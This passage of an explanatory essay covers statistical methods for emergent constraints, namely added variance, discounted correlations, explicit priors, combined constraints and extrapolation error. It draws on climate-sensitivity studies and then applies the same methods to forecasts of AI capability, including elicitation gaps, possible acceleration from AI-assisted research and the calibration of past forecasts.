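The first two terms are the scatter around the line and the measurement error. The third, σ_R, is the extra distance that the real Earth might lie from the line. The full version also lets the real slope and intercept differ from the fitted ones.

Williamson and Sansom set these quantities by asking how confident a scientist is that the relationship holds in reality. They interpret 66% confidence as a 17% chance that the true slope is zero or has the opposite sign. For the constraint from temperature swings, the fitted slope is 12.1 with a standard error of 2.65. A 17% chance of a slope at or below zero requires a standard deviation of about 12.7, nearly five times the standard error. The table gives the ranges Williamson and Sansom obtain.

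| Confidence in the relationship | 66% range | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2.19–3.43 °C | 1.23–4.36 °C |
| 90% | 2.09–3.53 °C | 0.91–4.70 °C |
| 66% | 1.81–3.79 °C | 0.20–5.35 °C |
| 50% | 1.56–4.05 °C | −0.45–5.97 °C |

Moderate doubt barely widens the ranges, but at 66% confidence they are about 60% wider than at 99%. The central estimate stays near 2.8 °C in every row, which is a weakness because someone who only half believes a constraint should also move partway back to their earlier estimate. Williamson and Sansom advise against using the method for relationships found by data mining, even with low confidence.

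They suggest imagining how far the line would move if modelling groups built a better generation of climate models. For some constraints, we can instead measure the change between two existing generations. Four of the estimates that Schlund and colleagues recalculated moved by 0.60, 0.47, 0.44 and −0.03 °C between CMIP5 and CMIP6, typically about 0.4 °C. That is a reasonable starting value for σ_R, though probably too low, since both generations may leave out the same processes.

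### Discounting the correlation

Bretherton and Caldwell (2020) proposed a correction that also moves the central estimate. As Williamson and colleagues describe it, they multiply the ratio of explained to unexplained variance by a factor α², which is at most one. If r is the original correlation, the discounted correlation r′ follows from

r′² / (1 − r′²) = α² · r² / (1 − r²)

The forecaster then uses r′ in the ordinary formulas. For a correlation of 0.8, the explained share of the variance is 0.64 and the unexplained share is 0.36, a ratio of 1.78. Halving the ratio gives 0.89, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.69. The line becomes flatter and the scatter around it larger, so the estimate moves towards the ensemble average and the interval widens. With α at zero, the forecaster ignores the constraint and uses the ensemble alone.

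Moving the estimate back towards the climate models' average is simple and sensible, but it protects only against a relationship that is weaker than it looks. It doesn't help if all the models are too cool.

### Stating the prior

In Bayesian statistics, a prior is what the forecaster believes about Y before seeing the measurement. The standard method doesn't ask for one. Renoult, Annan and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian framework for emergent constraints*, make it explicit by fitting the line the other way round, so that Y predicts X:

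X = c·Y + d + error

For every possible Y, this line gives the probability of the X that was measured. Bayes' theorem multiplies that probability by the prior:

probability of Y given X ∝ (probability of X given Y) × (prior probability of Y)

Renoult and colleagues applied this to the Last Glacial Maximum, the coldest part of the last ice age. They estimate that the tropics were then 2.2 ± 0.7 °C colder than before industrialization. X is this tropical cooling, and Y is climate sensitivity. Their main prior for climate sensitivity has a 90% range of 0.5 to 28.7 °C. The table shows the results of applying four methods to the same two generations of climate models.

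| Method | 90% range for climate sensitivity |
|---|---|
| Ensemble spread as the prior, as in Bowman and colleagues | 2.2–4.2 °C |
| Ordinary line fitting | 1.4–4.6 °C |
| Explicit, wide prior | 0.7–4.8 °C |
| The same, with added error for the gap between climate models and reality | 0.5–5.8 °C |

The last range is more than two and a half times as wide as the first, although both use the same climate models and measurement. The lower limits differ most because the correlation in this ensemble is fairly weak. When X and Y are unrelated, ordinary line fitting produces a flat line and returns the ensemble's average and spread, which readers can mistake for a finding. The explicit method returns the prior instead, so readers can see that the measurement contributed nothing.

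Renoult and colleagues had an ensemble like that. The newer of the two model generations showed no correlation on its own, yet ordinary line fitting still gave a range of 1.3–5.6 °C. Their own method gave 0.7–5.5 °C. They don't say that either range is closer to the truth.

Although the forecaster chooses the prior, the choice mattered little here among sensible priors. Replacing the main prior with a narrower curve changed the range to 0.9–4.8 °C, and treating every value from 0 to 10 °C as equally likely changed it to 0.6–5.4 °C. The choice would matter more if the correlation were weaker, but the standard method would then depend just as heavily on the ensemble.

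### Combining constraints

If one constraint leaves a wide interval, several might narrow it. With an explicit prior, adding a second constraint takes one extra step, which is to use the result of the first as the prior for the second. Renoult and colleagues combined the ice-age constraint with one from the mid-Pliocene, a warm period about three million years ago. Using only the latest version of each climate model, they got 0.7–5.2 °C from the first, 0.4–4.5 °C from the second, and 0.8–4.0 °C from both.

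The calculation treats the errors of the two constraints as independent. That is plausible because the temperature estimates come from different evidence, and ice sheets matter far more in one period than in the other. But a few climate models appear in both ensembles, so the constraints may share some errors.

Constraints from the present climate overlap much more. Suppose that two observables each have a correlation of 0.7 with Y, and a correlation of r₁₂ with each other. Together they explain this share of the variance in Y:

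R² = (0.7² + 0.7² − 2 · 0.7 · 0.7 · r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)

Using one observable alone leaves 71% of the original uncertainty. If two observables are related only because both depend on Y, r₁₂ is 0.49 and using both leaves 59%. If r₁₂ is 0.9, using both leaves 70%, so the second observable adds almost nothing.

Bretherton and Caldwell built two methods on this idea. One estimates all the correlations between observables, which can go wrong when there are few climate models and some observables are nearly identical. The other treats the observables as related only through Y, so it suits a short list of distinct constraints. For 11 constraints on climate sensitivity, the first method gave 4.1 ± 0.8 °C with no discount for overconfidence, and the second gave 4.0 ± 1.3 °C with a large discount (both ranges are two standard deviations).

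The undiscounted range excludes 3 °C, the IPCC's best estimate. Most of the 11 constraints imply a higher sensitivity than the climate-model average, so combining them gives a narrow range around a high value. If a shared error causes this tendency, adding a similar twelfth constraint would narrow the interval around the wrong value.

Taking the overlap of published ranges is no safer. Williamson and Sansom point out that each range depends on a different assumption about how the Earth relates to the climate models. Averaging the ranges summarizes scientists' judgements, which may be useful, but it doesn't objectively measure the uncertainty.

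### Two official verdicts

In 2020 Steven Sherwood, who had devised the mixing constraint with the highest range, led a large assessment of climate sensitivity. Williamson and colleagues report that the assessment gave little weight to constraints on climate sensitivity and relied more on observed temperature changes and studies of individual feedbacks. It estimated a total cloud feedback of 0.45 ± 0.33 watts per square metre per degree by combining estimates for separate cloud types.

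This approach avoids counting the same evidence twice. A constraint on climate sensitivity that works through low clouds partly repeats the evidence about low clouds, so counting both would make the result too confident. Evidence about one cloud type can also be correct even if climate models are wrong about another, whereas a constraint on total sensitivity is reliable only if the models are right about everything that matters.

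The IPCC gave constraints a larger role in its 2021 report, listing them as one of four lines of evidence alongside knowledge of climate processes, the temperature record and past climates. But neither assessment based its range on a single constraint, and the IPCC's likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C is wider than the ranges from several published constraints.

### The cost of extrapolation

A fitted line is least certain at its ends and beyond, which is where the next frontier language model usually lies. If M independent models have X values with an average of x̄, and s is their typical distance from the line, then the variance of a prediction at x is

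s² · (1 + 1/M + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²)

The 1 stands for the ordinary scatter. The term 1/M allows for error in the height of the line. The last term, which grows with the square of the distance from the average, allows for error in the line's slope. The table gives the prediction error as a multiple of s.

| Distance from the average X | 8 models | 15 models | 30 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the average | 1.06 | 1.03 | 1.02 |
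| One standard deviation | 1.13 | 1.07 | 1.03 |
| Two standard deviations | 1.30 | 1.16 | 1.08 |
| Three standard deviations | 1.55 | 1.31 | 1.16 |

M should be the effective sample size, which could realistically be eight for a new agent benchmark with a few dozen results from related language models. Because the forecaster also has to estimate s from the same few points, a 95% interval requires multiplying the forecast's standard error by 2.45 with eight models, or 2.05 with thirty, instead of the usual 1.96. If the predictor is three standard deviations from its mean, the 95% interval is then ±3.8s with eight models and ±2.4s with thirty.

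Suppose the law predicts a benchmark score of 80% and s is 0.45 on the logit scale. At three standard deviations from the average, the one-standard-deviation range is 70–87% with thirty independent language models and 67–89% with eight. The difference is modest, so having few language models is manageable as long as the line stays straight. The formula assumes that it does, so the range doesn't account for a bend beyond the data.

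### What remains of the narrowing

In the earlier invented example of the basic formula, measuring X as 3 changed the forecast of Y from 3 ± 0.75 to 3.6 ± 0.48. The table shows the same example with the corrections applied and σ_R set to 0.4.

| Calculation | Forecast of Y | Narrowing from ±0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic formula | 3.60 ± 0.48 | 35% |
| Line estimated from 8 independent models | 3.60 ± 0.54 | 28% |
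| Basic formula with added variance | 3.60 ± 0.63 | 16% |
| Ratio of explained to unexplained variance halved | 3.51 ± 0.57 | 24% |
| Explicit prior of 3 ± 1.5 | 3.80 ± 0.58 | 23% |
| 8 independent models and added variance | 3.60 ± 0.67 | 11% |
| The same, with X measured as 5 | 4.80 ± 0.82 | none |

The added variance removes more than half of the narrowing, and less than a third remains after also allowing for the small ensemble. A forecaster should have a reason for using both the added variance and the discounted correlation, because each allows for the possibility that the relationship holds less well in reality than in the ensemble.

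The explicit prior is harder to compare with the others. Someone who started at 3 ± 1.5 and reached 3.8 ± 0.58 has cut their uncertainty by more than half. The estimate is also higher than the basic one, because a wide prior pulls it less towards the ensemble average.

In the last row, X is three standard deviations above average, as it might be for a new frontier language model. The final interval is wider than the original one, but the measurement is still valuable because it moved the forecast from 3 to 4.8. At the frontier, emergent constraints may often be more useful for correcting the center of a forecast than for narrowing the interval.

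### What AI ensembles could be missing

The deep ocean in the planet example had little effect at first but later controlled the outcome. AI's contribution to its own development could do the same. People did nearly all the research behind most of the language models in existing fits, so the fits contain little information about what happens when AI does much of it. The upper end of Epoch AI's 90% interval for its capability index in January 2027 is 6 points above the central line, which rises by 14 points a year. If the pace doubled, the index would gain an extra 14 points a year and be 6 points above the central line after about five months.

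Limits on data, electricity or chips would have the opposite effect. Developers trained all the language models in the fits while they could still find more text and buy more computing power, so no curve through those models can show where growth will stop. This matters more for forecasts that start from a date or from planned compute than for predicting one benchmark score from another, because a language model held back by a data shortage will also score lower on the simple tests.

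Forecasts can also be wrong because of weak elicitation. Elicitation is the work of getting a language model to perform as well as it can, through better prompts, tools and scaffolds (the software around the model). A better scaffold nearly doubled Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on SWE-bench Verified. If evaluators test every model with a simple scaffold, the scores may fall close to a line that correctly predicts the next score obtained that way, but the line would still greatly underestimate what someone with more time and a stronger motive could get the model to do.

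The hardest omission to account for is an ability that no benchmark measures. Widening the interval around a coding score gives no information about a model's ability to manipulate people or run a laboratory. Developers can most easily train for the tasks that are easiest to score, so unmeasured abilities may develop at quite different speeds from measured ones.

For the omissions a forecaster can name, separate scenarios are better than one symmetrical σ_R. If scenario i has probability p_i, mean μ_i and standard deviation σ_i, the combined forecast has

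mean μ = Σ p_i · μ_i

variance = Σ p_i · [σ_i² + (μ_i − μ)²]

Suppose there is a 70% chance that a capability index gains 14 ± 3 points next year and a 30% chance that AI-assisted research raises the gain to 28 ± 6. The combined forecast is 18.2 ± 7.6. Its uncertainty is two and a half times that of the first scenario, mostly because the two scenarios are far apart. A forecaster should publish both scenarios alongside the combined forecast, which doesn't show that a gain of about 22 points is less likely than one near either 14 or 28.

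### Have the intervals for AI held up?

A forecaster's intervals are calibrated if they contain the true value as often as the forecaster says they will, so nine out of ten 90% intervals should contain it. AI capability forecasts have only a short track record.

| Forecast | What it promised | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues' benchmark scores | 95% intervals | Nearly all scores fell inside |
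| Epoch AI's capability index, August 2026 | 90% interval | The record was 2 points below the line, inside the interval |
| Cotra's time horizon for the end of 2026 | 60% chance of 15–40 hours | About 40 hours by November |
| The AI Futures Model's pace of progress, November 2026 | Less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more | METR's measurements implied 1.7 |

The two clear successes were comparatively easy because Cai and colleagues had data from smaller members of the same model families, and Epoch AI's line was only about two months old. The other two forecasts were about how fast AI would progress, and both were too low or close to it. The same acceleration in 2026 probably caused both failures, so they aren't independent.

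Four cases can't establish calibration. Suppose a forecaster's 90% intervals contain the truth only 70% of the time. With 20 independent forecasts, a reasonable rule is to suspect overconfidence if 15 or fewer intervals contain the truth. That rule would flag this forecaster about three-quarters of the time and wrongly flag a calibrated one about 4% of the time. Twenty forecasts about systems released in the same few months provide much less evidence, because one surprise can make them all miss.

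Counting successes also rewards useless intervals, such as the range of almost eight years that Pimpale and colleagues gave for an AI research benchmark. Statisticians therefore use a score that penalizes width as well as misses. For a 90% interval it is

score = width + 20 × (distance by which the result falls outside)

and lower is better. An interval of 60–80% for a benchmark score gets 20 points if the result is 75% and 80 points if it is 83%. An interval of 40–100% gets 60 points either way. The wide interval wins only when the narrow one misses by more than two points.

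A forecaster can also use past errors to correct new intervals. To do this, the forecaster divides each error by the standard deviation stated at the time, squares the results, averages them and takes the square root. This gives the factor by which to widen the next interval. If four forecasts were too low by 0.5, 2.0, 1.5 and 1.8 stated standard deviations, the factor is 1.56. Because all four were too low, the forecaster should also raise the central estimate, and then widen the interval by less. The past forecasts must be as hard as the new one, so the tests should leave out whole model families and, where possible, a whole generation of training methods. A widening factor based on four independent forecasts is uncertain by about a third, and one based on twenty by about a sixth.
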